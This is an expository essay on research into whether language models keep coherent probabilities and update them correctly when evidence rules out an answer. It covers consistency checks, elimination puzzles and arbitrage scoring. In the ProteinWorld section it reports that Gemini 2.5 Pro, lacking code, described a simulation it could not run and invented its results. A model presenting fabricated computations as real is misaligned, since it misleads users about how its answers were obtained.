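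People can also raise their confidence in one hypothesis as their confidence in another falls, without thinking of the two as parts of one total. In *(Non) complementary updating of belief in two hypotheses*, McKenzie (1999) taught people about two illnesses in a way meant to make their confidence in each independent. Encouraging them to consider the other illness made their changes in confidence more complementary, and a further experiment produced fully complementary changes.

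### Questions in separate conversations

The same problem arises with language models. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) mainly studied how models update on evidence, but they also tested whether a model's forecasts could all come from one set of probabilities. They wrote 30 scenarios about future events. In ten, they asked about an event and its opposite, the smallest possible partition. In another ten, they asked about six thresholds, where passing a harder one means passing the easier ones too. In the last ten, they asked the same question in two wordings.

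When models answered each question in a separate conversation, their answers often contradicted each other. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro put 35% on a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026, and 88% on neither happening. It gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbass by the end of October, and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation. When models answered the related questions in a single conversation, with their earlier answers visible, the violation rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4, a smaller open model. It also fell markedly for Qwen 2.5, the oldest of the three.

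The high failure rate across conversations is partly due to a strict test. Filbry and colleagues count any deviation, so a pair of forecasts that totals 105% fails just as the Taiwan pair does at 123%. They also sampled the answers with some randomness, and a model whose figures vary by a few points between attempts would fail most of these tests even if its averages were perfectly coherent. With six thresholds, there are fifteen pairs that could come out in the wrong order. Some of the rewordings also change the meaning a little, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Still, variation of a few points wouldn't produce the Taiwan pair's total of 123%.

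Better calibration doesn't seem to make a model's confidence coherent. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou use a set of tests called CoherenceBench to check whether a model's confidence follows the rules of probability. Models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time. Neither common methods for reducing calibration error nor step-by-step reasoning changed the structural violations. A workshop version, *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, adds a training method that penalises a model whenever someone could make a sure profit by betting against its figures. This improved coherence more than training on the Brier score did, including on kinds of questions outside the training set. Training can therefore make a model's answers more compatible, but it may do so by teaching patterns of answering rather than by creating a shared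 pool of probability.

### One option per forecaster

Judging an event and its opposite is like the two-suspect case, which people handle best. Longer lists of possibilities are harder. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, studies systems that give each part of a question to a different model. In one example, four models forecast which sector would produce the largest stock-market debut by a US AI start-up in 2026. Each model answered a yes-or-no question about one sector, with no mention of the others, and the four probabilities totalled 250%.

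Kotawala measures incoherence as the straight-line distance from a set of figures to the nearest coherent set. Here the nearest coherent figures are 37.5 points lower for each sector, so the distance is 0.75. In the main experiment, Kotawala randomly assigned the options in 67 partitions from the prediction market Polymarket among four mid-sized models. The combined figures were incoherent 94% of the time. With a panel of larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, this rose to 97.8%, but the average distance fell from 0.118 to 0.072.

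These rates reflect disagreement between models, so they don't show that any single model lacks a pool. Before combining the answers, Kotawala had adjusted each model's figures to make them coherent over the whole partition. If one detective gives B 60% and C 40%, and another gives B 30% and C 70%, then taking B's figure from the first and C's from the second yields 130%, even though each detective's own figures add up to 100%. In a control experiment, Kotawala replaced the panel with four separate runs of one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the average distance on partitions was still 0.058, about half the original. So the model divided the same total differently from one run to the next.

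Kotawala tried three repairs that rely on the models themselves:

- Giving each model search results made matters slightly worse, with the average distance rising from 0.260 to 0.283 on 30 partitions.
- Telling each model about the partition brought the average down to 0.066, but more than half of the partitions remained above 0.05.
- Having another model combine the answers reached 0.028 on 100 partitions, but it made seven of them worse.

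A simple calculation that moves the figures to the nearest coherent set removed all the incoherence in about a millisecond. Kotawala acknowledges that the comparison favours the calculation, which is given the rule that the options must total one, while the models have to infer it from the text.

Incoherence can also cost money. Kotawala imagined someone who splits a stake among the options in proportion to the combined figures. Over 1,770 bets with known results, repairing the figures first would have gained 0.115 nats per bet, and 0.60 on partitions alone. Nats measure growth on a logarithmic scale, so a gain of 0.115 multiplies the typical payoff by about 1.12, and 0.60 by about 1.8. But proportional betting already divides by the total, so on a partition the stakes add up to one with or without the repair. The gain there must come from the repair's method, which adds or subtracts the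 same amount everywhere instead of dividing. Under two other betting rules that themselves make the figures coherent, the gain was only 0.006 nats, compared with 0.168 for proportional betting on the same 1,252 bets.

The method used to make probabilities total 100% also affects what happens when an answer is ruled out. Suppose separate questions give A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 50% and 30%, a total of 150%. Dividing each by the total gives about 47%, 33% and 20%, while subtracting the same amount from each gives about 53%, 33% and 13%. If B is then ruled out and its probability is shared between A and C in proportion to their own, A rises to 70% with the divided figures and 80% with the subtracted ones. A tester who starts with figures that don't total 100% therefore has to choose a correction method before working out the right answer to compare with.

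### Rescaling inflated answers

In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) suggest that separate questions can inflate the total because a model with little information about a subject tends to accept whatever claim the prompt contains. They call this tendency suggestibility. For example, a model with no information about a person named Kang Ji-hwan might put 60% on the claim that Kang was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% on 1990. Wang and Stengel-Eskin add that this may not be strictly irrational, since each prompt contains different information. A person who hears a stranger ask "Was it 1980?" might also take the question as a hint.

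The elimination formula breaks down on such figures. If 1980 is ruled out, it gives 1990 a probability of 0.60 / 0.40, or 150%.

Their method, DINCO, has the model produce alternatives to its answer, asks for its confidence in each one separately, and divides its confidence in the main answer by the total for all the answers. If the model gives 60% to each of two years, the total is 120% and its confidence in the main answer falls to 50%. DINCO uses a second model to compare the answers, and gives less weight to alternatives that repeat one another or don't contradict the main answer. If the total is below 100%, DINCO keeps the original figure, because the list may be missing the answer the model would favour.

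This calculation assumes that the model has a coherent hidden confidence in each answer, and that suggestibility multiplies it by about the same factor for every rival answer to a question. If so, the ratios between the confidence values for separate answers would be reliable even when the values themselves are not, and dividing would correct them. Wang and Stengel-Eskin give some evidence for suggestibility. On 1,000 trivia questions, the small model Qwen3-8B's total confidence across all the candidate answers was higher on average when its own answer was wrong.

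DINCO also improves calibration. On trivia questions, it reduced the average calibration error by 0.099 compared with the next best method. But the final score averages the rescaled confidence with a measure of how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, so the improvement can't be attributed to rescaling alone. Better calibration also doesn't show that the hidden confidence exists. Dividing by the total would help whenever totals are higher on questions the model can't answer, even if there was never a coherent set of probabilities to recover.

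### A secret choice that changes

A pool might also exist inside a conversation without appearing in the text. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for something simpler, a choice that a model makes without stating it, in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. They gave a model ten numbers, told it to pick one secretly, and had a second model ask yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which number it had picked, then continued the original game without that question.

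OpenAI's GPT-4o changed its choice at least once in every game, and in 43% of turns on average. When it chose from ten varied things instead of numbers, it changed in 23% of turns. The other models, from 2024 and 2025, also changed in nearly every game. They kept to one target only if the conversation stated it. Extra training that penalised shifts in the model's probabilities reduced changes in one open model from 37% of turns to 14%, but it still changed its choice at least once in 95% of games.

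Some of these changes may be trivial. DeepSeek-V3.1 switched from one candidate to another in 38% of turns, although its probabilities for the ten candidates hardly changed between turns. That would happen if two candidates were almost tied and kept swapping places. GPT-4o's probabilities changed much more.

A player who had picked a number would keep nearly all the probability on it throughout the game, while a player who made one up whenever someone asked should spread the probability over every number that fits the answers so far. Each new answer would rule some of those numbers out. The models behaved more like the second player, so one could use the same copies of the conversation to check whether the surviving numbers keep their old ratios.

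### No pool, or a pool that needs a list

One reading is that a language model answers every question afresh, with no lasting pool of probability. Filbry and colleagues lean toward this reading and think the clashes between conversations reflect "the absence of a persistent common representation" rather than an inability to apply the rules. The other reading is that a model can divide a single total among the options, but only when all of them are in its context.

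The good results within one conversation don't show that competing answers share one pool of probability. Once a model has written that a blockade has a 35% chance, it can get a coherent figure for no blockade just by subtracting from 100. As with McKenzie's subjects, the two figures can add up to 100% without coming from a common pool. A better test would show the model every option but none of its earlier figures.

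Kotawala's prompt about the partition reduced the average distance from 0.260 to 0.066, even though different models were forecasting the different options. Knowing the alternatives was enough to bring the total much nearer to one. In a separate experiment on 20 partitions, Kotawala showed each model the other options, the rule that they must total one, and the other models' earlier figures. The average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but every partition remained incoherent. Perfect reasoners could fail in the same way, so this isn't clear evidence that the models fail to share a total. If two forecasters each say 60%, and each sees the other's figure and drops to 40%, their new total is 80%. When a single reasoning model could consult the others and submit all the figures itself, all 200 sets were coherent.

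This evidence favours the second reading, at least for the probabilities that recent models state. It also fits much of the first, since a model can build a pool from the list it is given without carrying one between conversations. But it changes what an elimination test measures, because a model that builds a new pool each time doesn't move probability from A to B when A is cleared. It divides 100% between B and C from scratch, and their ratio stays the same only if the process that first produced it works the same way again.

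A tester can allow for this by naming all the suspects in every prompt and measuring how much the ratio of B's probability to C's varies before A has an alibi. If it ranges from 1.2 to 1.9, a ratio of 1.8 after A's alibi is no evidence that the alibi changed it. Similarly, a forecaster that fails a check on its conditional forecasts may already have been incoherent in its unconditional ones.

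## Updating when evidence in the prompt excludes an answer

A model that sees every suspect in one prompt can usually make their probabilities add up to 100%. If the prompt also contains evidence that rules out one of them, the model has to give that suspect zero probability and divide the total correctly among the others. In several experiments, models gave the excluded suspect zero but gave the others the wrong probabilities.

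### Elimination in a small transformer

Almost all language models today are transformers, networks built around attention, which lets the computation at each token draw on earlier tokens. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tested whether transformers can eliminate possibilities exactly. They trained small transformers on puzzles for which they could calculate the correct probabilities at every step.

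One puzzle works like a cloakroom with 20 tickets and 20 coats. Each ticket belongs to a different coat, and the matching changes at random from game to game. The model sees one ticket at a time and has to give a probability for every coat before it sees the right one. At ticket k, it has already seen k − 1 coats leave, so none of those can be the answer, and the remaining coats are equally likely.

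Agarwal and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and n equally likely options have log2(n) bits. With V coats at the start, the correct entropy at ticket k is therefore

H(k) = log2(V − k + 1).

With 20 equally likely coats, the entropy starts at 4.32 bits and falls to two bits when four coats are left and one bit when two are left. Early eliminations reduce it very little, with the first removing only 0.07 bits, while going from two coats to one removes a whole bit.

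The transformer had 2.67 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. On 2,000 matchings absent from its training data, its entropy differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average. It can't have memorized the answers, because 20 coats allow about 2.4 quintillion matchings. Entropy slightly overstates the fit, since it hardly changes when an even distribution becomes a little uneven. When Agarwal and colleagues compared the full distributions, they found that about 2.7% of the model's probability was misplaced.

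To see how the model updated its probabilities when coats were ruled out, Agarwal and colleagues disabled parts of it. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, and each head selects which earlier tokens to draw on. Disabling one head in the first layer made the model's probabilities badly wrong, and no other head mattered as much. This head represents different tokens by nearly perpendicular directions, which helps later layers tell them apart. There, attention narrows to the coats that are still available. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the first-layer head represents the set of possibilities and that the later layers eliminate some of them. Disabling the head can't prove that it has this role, because a head that only passed on the names of the coats would be just as necessary.

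A network can eliminate possibilities without attention. An LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a fixed-size memory from token to token, was off by at most 0.009 bits on the same puzzle. The puzzle only requires tracking which coats are gone, and the LSTM's memory can do that. A network with neither attention nor memory was off by 1.85 bits.

The remaining coats are always equally likely, so the cloakroom puzzle can't show whether a model follows the proportional rule or splits the probability equally. If 20 coats have a 5% chance each and one is ruled out, both rules give each remaining coat a 1/19 chance. Another puzzle in the study has unequal probabilities: a system moves at random among five hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, and the model has to track how uncertain the hidden state is. A transformer's entropy was within 0.0001 bits of the correct value over 20 steps,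 the length it was trained on, and within 0.03 bits over 50. So small transformers can handle unequal probabilities, at least when the evidence mostly makes states less likely without excluding them. A cloakroom puzzle with some pairings more common than others would test exclusion and unequal probabilities together.

These networks learned to eliminate possibilities because doing so lowered their training loss. A network trained to predict the next token gets its lowest average loss by giving each continuation the probability it has in the training data. Those are the right probabilities for the coats in the cloakroom, but in ordinary text they are the probabilities of what somebody would write next. A novelist who clears the first suspect, for example, usually has a particular replacement in mind.

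### Dice with one face excluded

General-purpose models have done worse on similar problems. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, an earlier version of their paper on implicit and explicit answers, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) tested eleven open models that were among the best of their size in May 2024. A typical prompt described a fair die, added a condition such as the result being even, and ended just before the number. The researchers recorded the token probabilities of the possible numbers. They also asked for the probability of a particular result in a separate multiple-choice question.

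With no evidence about the result, the larger models nearly always chose the right multiple-choice answer for the probability of a fair die's face, but their token probabilities were uneven and usually favoured 1. When the prompt ruled out some faces, the token probabilities of those faces fell close to zero, but the multiple-choice answers were often wrong. For a four-sided die that had landed on an even number greater than 2, which can only be 4, ten of the eleven models chose a wrong probability at least 95% of the time.

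The token probabilities of the remaining faces were less reliable, and they depended heavily on which face the prompt had excluded. For each test, the paper's appendix gives the largest gap between a model's probability for any outcome and the correct one. These are the averages for the eleven models in their raw form, before training as assistants:

| | Nothing excluded | Middle outcome excluded | First outcome excluded |
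|---|---|---|---|
| One die | 11 points | 13 points | 32 points |
| Total of two dice | 8 points | 12 points | 24 points |

With one die, excluding the middle face barely changed the error, while excluding the first face tripled it. The models' existing biases don't seem large enough to explain this. If a model starts with every face of a six-sided die within 11 points of the correct 17% and then follows the proportional rule, no remaining face can end up more than about 18 points off. For a four-sided die, the limit is about 23 points. The average error of 32 points is larger than both limits, although averages over dice of different sizes can hide exceptions.

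The models therefore probably didn't simply scale up their old probabilities. They may have given one remaining face, such as 2, far more than its share, or left too much probability on 1 because the prompt had just mentioned it. The published gaps can't distinguish between these explanations, but the low probabilities that Mondal and colleagues report for excluded faces make the first more likely.

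Mentioning a number did affect the error, even when it ruled out nothing new. "Even and not 1" means the same as "even", because 1 is odd. For a four-sided die, adding "and not 1" still increased the error for seven of the eleven models. Mistral-7B's error rose from 6 points to 33.

The totals of two dice have unequal probabilities, so in principle they can distinguish the proportional rule from an equal split. With two four-sided dice, the middle total, 5, has a probability of 25%. If the total isn't 5, the proportional rule gives a total of 4 a probability of 25%, and an equal split gives it 23%. An average error of 12 points is far too large to show which rule the models were closer to.

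### Choosing the wrong answer

*It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (Balepur, Palta and Rudinger, 2023) tested whether language models could eliminate wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, as students often do in exams. The study used 500 questions from each of four sets on science and common sense, and reduced each question to one right and one wrong option. One prompt asked for the right option and another asked for the wrong one, each with ten worked examples.

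When a question has only two options, naming the wrong one requires the same information as naming the right one. But all the models, which came from the GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Falcon families, were less accurate at naming the wrong option on every set of questions. The smallest models often did worse than chance, which would happen if they tended to name the right option even when asked for the wrong one. Balepur and colleagues suspect that models pick up this habit from training text, which explains right answers far more often than wrong ones.

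The models' choices of right and wrong options also conflicted. On one set of science questions, GPT-3.5 chose the same option as right 98% of the time when asked twice, but its choice of the wrong option was consistent with its choice of the right one only 72% of the time. Written reasoning didn't reliably help. In many failed attempts, the model argued that an option was right after the prompt had asked why it was wrong.

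Mistakes like these accumulate over a longer list. When Llama 2 models eliminated options one by one and then chose from what was left, their accuracy fell with every elimination. If each elimination keeps the right answer 90% of the time, the right answer will still be there after three eliminations only 73% of the time.

These experiments tested which option a model would exclude. A model that does this badly could still divide the probability correctly once an option has been excluded for it. The results are also from 2023, and the gap between naming right and wrong options was already smaller in the larger models, so later models probably do better.

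### Twenty questions and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues tested newer models on long series of clues. In their version of Twenty Questions, the model has up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. After each answer, it rates how well every animal on its current list fits all the answers so far, and the researchers rescale the ratings to add up to one.

They compare the result with a Bayesian calculation that uses the model's own estimates of how likely each answer is for each animal. For example, a model might assign "yes" a 90% probability as the answer to "Does it swim?" if the animal is an otter, and 30% if it is a cat. A "yes" should then triple the otter's probability relative to the cat's. A model with inaccurate estimates can still match the calculation perfectly, as long as it applies them consistently.

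The other test, ProteinWorld, has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model's judgments. Each world contains eight proteins with invented names, so the model can't have learned about them in training. The prompt gives each protein's starting probability and describes how its properties vary. The model chooses among six laboratory experiments, receives the results, and gives a new probability for every protein. There were five worlds, and each protein was the correct answer once, for a total of 40 runs.

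To measure the errors, Filbry and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the correct probability of a possibility and q is the model's, the divergence is

D = sum of p × log(p / q) over all the possibilities.

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and it grows quickly when the model gives very little probability to something that is actually likely.

In one example, Gemma 4 excluded the right possibilities but divided the remaining probability badly. Four proteins started at 25% each, and one measurement practically ruled out two of them. Without reasoning before its answer, Gemma 4 correctly assigned 0% to those two. It gave the other two, Xylocorein and Nebulase, 64% and 36%, but the correct figures were 97% and 3%.

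Unlike A's alibi, this measurement also helps distinguish between the remaining answers, favouring Xylocorein over Nebulase by about 29 to 1. The proportional rule alone would have left the two equally probable. The model shifted towards Xylocorein, but only to a ratio of 1.8 to 1.

With natural logarithms, the divergence in this example is about 0.32. Wrongly giving zero to a protein with a true probability of 26% would contribute about 3.3, or ten times as much. That contribution would be infinite if Filbry and colleagues didn't replace zeros with one in a million. They chose a measure that penalizes this error heavily because a Bayesian can never raise a hypothesis's probability from zero, whatever later evidence shows.

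None of the five models tested without reasoning updated accurately in either game. Their divergence was already large after a few clues. By the end, the average probability they gave the right answer was more than 30 percentage points below that of a Bayesian player that chose its own questions or experiments.

Three of the models could also reason before answering, which helped a lot. In the simpler version of ProteinWorld, their divergence fell almost to zero. On the four-protein example, Gemma 4 worked out how likely the measurement was for each protein, applied Bayes' rule and got the correct figures to three decimal places. In Twenty Questions, Gemma 4 was mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were arithmetic mistakes or cases where the model ran out of space to reason before it finished. The models wasted some of that space repeatedly rechecking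 answers that were already right.

In the harder version of ProteinWorld, the properties depend on one another in complicated ways, and no simple formula gives the answer. The usual solution is to simulate the experiment many times with random numbers. These are the probabilities that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in one such case with four proteins:

| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
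|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

With reasoning alone, Gemini recognized that it needed a simulation, described one it couldn't run, and invented the results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned from the proteins' average properties and ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being the right one. It moved that probability to the other two but didn't preserve their ratio, making Chronocortin 1.2 times as likely as Glycorectin instead of 1.7 times. When Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct simulation, and its probability for each protein was within two percentage points of the correct value. It also did about as well as the Bayesian player over the full set of hard runs.

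The strongest current models should do at least as well as the ones in these tests, which were Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, and models small enough to run on a single good machine. When a prompt supplies all the numbers, a test mainly measures whether the model has the room and the tools to calculate. If a reasoning model is told that suspects A, B and C have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that A has an alibi, it will very likely answer 60% for B and 40% for C. The right answer is harder to determine when the starting probabilities are the model's own.

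### When exact updating gives worse answers

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, studied updates of this second kind. They calculated the exact Bayesian update from the model's own probabilities for a set of hypotheses and its own judgments of how likely the evidence would be under each. They called the difference between this update and the probabilities the model gives after seeing the evidence the *information processing gap*.

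Some methods of incorporating the evidence gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb the model had learned. Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often led to better results on the task than exact updating did.

Bayes' rule makes the best use of evidence only if its inputs are right. Suppose B and C are equally likely, and two witnesses, each reliable 80% of the time, both name B. A model that treats the witnesses as independent and applies Bayes' rule exactly gives B a probability of 94%. But if the second witness was only repeating the first, the correct probability is 80%. A model that also assumes independence but estimates 85% without calculating violates Bayes' rule, yet its answer is closer to the correct one. Over many such cases, its forecasts for B would have an average Brier score of 0.163, against 0.180 for the exact update (lower is better).

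Chen and colleagues also conclude that language models' assumptions about how the evidence arises must be wrong somewhere, or *misspecified* in statistical terms. Another possibility is that a model's final answer uses information missing from its stated judgments. For example, the answer might allow for two witnesses sounding alike, even if the model doesn't mention the similarity when asked about each witness separately.

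The same thing can happen when a suspect is ruled out. Suppose B starts ahead of C only because the model favours names near the top of a list. If B and C are equally likely, the proportional rule preserves the mistake, and splitting the excluded suspect's probability equally between them comes closer to the truth.

A model that fails a test of the proportional rule may therefore still forecast well. But ignoring the rule isn't necessarily better, since a deviation that happens to cancel one mistake may make the next one worse. When exact updating does badly, it makes sense to look for the faulty assumption, and Chen and colleagues propose their gap as a tool for finding such problems.

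Experiments with biased coins also point to faulty starting probabilities. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues found that models often began with the wrong probabilities for how a coin would land but then broadly followed Bayes' rule as they saw more flips. The dice results suggest that a model's starting probabilities aren't enough to predict its later ones, because the error after the first face was excluded was larger than the starting bias seemed able to produce.

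### Consistency and model size

Larger models seem to update more consistently with Bayes' theorem. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* using short texts, such as one in which a speaker names a favourite author. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" before and after the speaker mentioned liking social observers. They also measured the probability that the model gave to a fan of each author making that remark.

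As with the informant's report, the old ratio should change by the factor by which the remark favours one author over the other. Imran and colleagues took logarithms, which turn factors into amounts to add:

expected change = log [ P(remark if Austen) / P(remark if Shakespeare) ]

observed change = log (ratio after the remark) − log (ratio before it).

The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between the expected and observed changes over 6,460 combinations, each consisting of two possibilities, a remark and some earlier conversation. It ranged from 0.48 for the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion weights. Across all the models, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size.

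The coefficient can be high even when the errors are large, because correlation ignores scale. A model that always updated exactly half as much as it should would score 1. Every model updated too little. For the Qwen model, the observed change was on average 0.48 times the expected one, so a remark that favoured Austen by 10 to 1 would typically move the ratio by a factor of about three. The change was in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time. Imran and colleagues aren't sure why the updates were so small, but they suspect this is related to the remarks being much less probable as text than the authors' names.

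Updates that are too small would leave too much probability on an eliminated suspect. Suppose A's alibi is strong enough to cut the odds that A is guilty from 1:1 to 1:100. A model that moves half as far on the logarithmic scale stops at 1:10, which leaves A with 9% instead of 1%. B and C would keep their 3:2 ratio, because the alibi doesn't favour one over the other. Scatter around the trend would disturb that ratio, however. Even for the Qwen model, the expected changes account for only about 55% of the variation in the observed ones.

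The models in this study were small, had no training as assistants and had no chance to reason, so the trend may not hold for current models. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) found no improvement in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Imran and colleagues think the results may differ because the earlier study measured the size of the errors, which can penalize a model for giving more confident answers.

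Bayesian updating also requires that, on average, a model's probability after the next piece of evidence equal its current one. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) discusses this requirement, known as the martingale property. Before the police check A, for example, B is at 30%. A has a 50% chance of being found guilty, which would lower B to zero, and a 50% chance of being cleared, which would raise B to 60%. The average is 30%. If a model gave B 80% after A's alibi, the average would be 40%, so it should have put B at 40% from the start. In 2024, Falck, Wang and Holmes found that language models violated the martingale property in experiments with artificial data.

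### Deleting an option

Another way to test redistribution is to delete A from the list of options without telling the model. The model might first choose among A, B and C, and then, in a new conversation, between B and C. In theories of choice, the principle of *independence of irrelevant alternatives* holds that the ratio of B's probability to C's should be the same both times.

Deleting an option is slightly different from giving evidence against it. If the question says that one of the listed suspects is guilty, then deleting A implies that A is innocent, and the proportional rule applies. If it doesn't say so, the model might reasonably conclude that the true culprit is missing from the list. The proportional rule can also fail when options overlap. On a list with "a museum guard", "a night guard" and "a dealer", a model may divide its suspicion of the guards between two entries. Deleting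 one of them should then raise the other's probability far more than the dealer's.

Balepur and colleagues cut their questions down to two options, but they didn't compare the models' preferences before and after. Mondal and colleagues used evidence to exclude outcomes, but they compared the results with fair dice, not with each model's own starting ratios. So neither study shows whether two remaining answers with unequal probabilities keep their ratio.

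The number of answers such a test needs depends heavily on the starting probabilities. Suppose a tester can only count the model's choices and wants an 80% chance of telling the proportional rule from an equal split at the 5% significance level. This takes about 770 answers if the model starts with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, but only about 33 if it starts with 50%, 45% and 5%.

The order of the list can also mislead the tester. Deleting A moves B into first place, and the models in the dice study tended to favour whatever came first, so B could gain more than its share because of its position. To prevent this, the tester can put A last or shuffle the options in every prompt.

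## Testing forecasters with conditional questions

Before an election, a tester can ask a forecaster a conditional question, such as how likely B is to win if A doesn't. If A wins, nobody will learn whether the answer was good. But the tester can immediately compare the answer with the forecaster's other probabilities.

Researchers call this kind of comparison a *consistency check*. The tester writes a set of logically related questions, gets a separate forecast for each, and checks whether the forecasts meet a condition that every coherent set meets. In the simplest case, the forecasts for an event and its opposite must add up to one. Software testers have long used a similar method. For example, without sorting anything by hand, they can check that a sorting program gives the same result whatever order the list arrives in.

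In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed consistency checks for AI systems whose answers people can't easily judge, including game-playing programs and forecasters. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed some very simple checks. Their probabilities for an event and its opposite didn't always add up to one, and some of their forecasts for sports records went up and down over time, although a record can only improve.

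Each of these checks had its own scoring scale, and most of the scales were linear. A forecaster that gave an event 50% and its opposite 60% got the same score as one that gave them 89% and 1%, because both totals miss 100% by ten points. Yet the second mistake seems much worse, since the forecaster gives a 1% chance to something that its other answer implies is 11% likely. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) replaced these scales with a common one and set out ten checks, three of which use conditional questions.

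### From a general check to an elimination check

Write F(X) for the forecast that X will happen. The check that Paleka and colleagues call COND uses any two events P and Q, and its condition is

F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q).

If there is a 60% chance of rain, and a 50% chance that the match is cancelled if it rains, there should be a 30% chance that it rains and the match is cancelled.

Now let P be "A doesn't win" and Q be "B wins". Only one candidate can win, so if B wins then A doesn't, and "A doesn't win and B wins" comes to the same thing as "B wins". The condition becomes

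F(not-A) × F(B given not-A) = F(B).

This is the *elimination check*. Dividing both sides by F(not-A) gives the formula from the missing painting.

The same condition follows from another of the ten checks, EXPEVIDENCE, which says that a forecast should equal the average of the forecasts for each way things could turn out:

F(B) = F(B given A) × F(A) + F(B given not-A) × (1 − F(A)).

B can't win if A does, so the first term is zero. The rest is the elimination check, but with one minus the forecast for A instead of a separate forecast for not-A. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* tests language models against the same averaging law, using estimates for a population and for smaller and smaller groups within it.

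The choice between the two versions matters when a forecaster's probabilities for A and not-A don't add up to 100%. Suppose it puts A at 50%, not-A at 60%, B at 30%, and B given not-A at 50%. Multiplying the forecasts for not-A and for B given not-A gives 30%, which matches the forecast for B. If the tester instead calculates not-A by subtracting the forecast for A from 100%, the product is 25%, which is 5 points too low. A careful tester would ask about both A and not-A, and report any mismatch between them as a separate failure.

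The published checks cover conditional probability in general, of which elimination is a special case. One set of questions in the benchmark is about whether the space industry's yearly revenue will exceed $1 trillion, given that the Democrats do or don't win the House of Representatives. The election result may bear on the industry's revenue, but neither outcome rules out any level of revenue. Paleka and colleagues don't report separately on cases in which the condition rules out a competing answer, so their results are indirect evidence about elimination. Models might do better in those cases, because in an election with three candidates, for example, it is obvious that the probabilities must sum to 1. They might also do worse, since models have struggled with questions about which answer is wrong.

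### Turning an inconsistency into a profit

Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election and will bet at those odds. Someone could sell it a 60-cent ticket on each party that pays a dollar if that party wins. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out at most one dollar. This is *arbitrage*, a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens because the probabilities are incoherent.

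Paleka and colleagues measure an inconsistency by the largest total profit that a trader could guarantee by exploiting it. They treat the forecaster's probabilities as the opening prices of a market maker that changes its prices as people trade. If the prices were fixed, a trader could repeat the same bets forever, and even a tiny inconsistency would yield unlimited profit. A trader who moves a price from p to r earns log(r / p) if the event happens and log((1 − r) / (1 − p)) if it doesn't. The market maker cancels a conditional bet if its condition fails, so a bet on B given not-A earns nothing if A wins.

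Take a forecaster that gives A a 50% chance of losing, B a 40% chance of winning if A loses, and B a 30% chance of winning overall. The product is 20%, when it should be 30%. The best the trader can do is to move the three prices to about 0.529, 0.466 and 0.247, which are coherent because 0.529 × 0.466 is 0.247. These are the trader's earnings, in natural logarithms:

| Winner | Bet on not-A (0.5 to 0.529) | Bet on B given not-A (0.4 to 0.466) | Bet on B (0.3 to 0.247) | Total |
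|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.0600 | cancelled | +0.0735 | +0.0135 |
| B | +0.0566 | +0.1529 | −0.1960 | +0.0135 |
| C | +0.0566 | −0.1166 | +0.0735 | +0.0135 |

The trader loses on at least one bet in every case but always ends up 0.0135 ahead. For this check, there is a formula for the profit. If x is F(not-A) × F(B given not-A) and y is F(B), it is

−2 log( √(xy) + √((1 − x)(1 − y)) ).

Paleka and colleagues count a forecaster as failing if a trader could make a profit of 0.01 or more from its forecasts. A trader could make roughly that much from a forecaster that gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The forecaster in the example therefore narrowly fails.

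The proportional rule leaves the forecasts for A and B unchanged and raises the conditional forecast from 40% to 60%. The trader changes all three forecasts a little and raises the conditional forecast only to 47%. Both results are coherent, and we cannot tell from the numbers which of the original forecasts was bad.

The threshold is also quite lenient. With the same forecasts for not-A and B, the mistakes from the missing painting would score as follows:

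| Forecast for B if A loses | How the forecaster got it | Guaranteed profit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Proportional rule | 0 | Pass |
| 55% | Equal split | 0.0008 | Pass |
| 80% | Everything to the favourite | 0.011 | Fail |
| 30% | No change | 0.033 | Fail |

Any answer from about 43% to 79% would pass. If A, B and C start at 50%, 45% and 5%, an equal split narrowly fails, with a profit of 0.0105.

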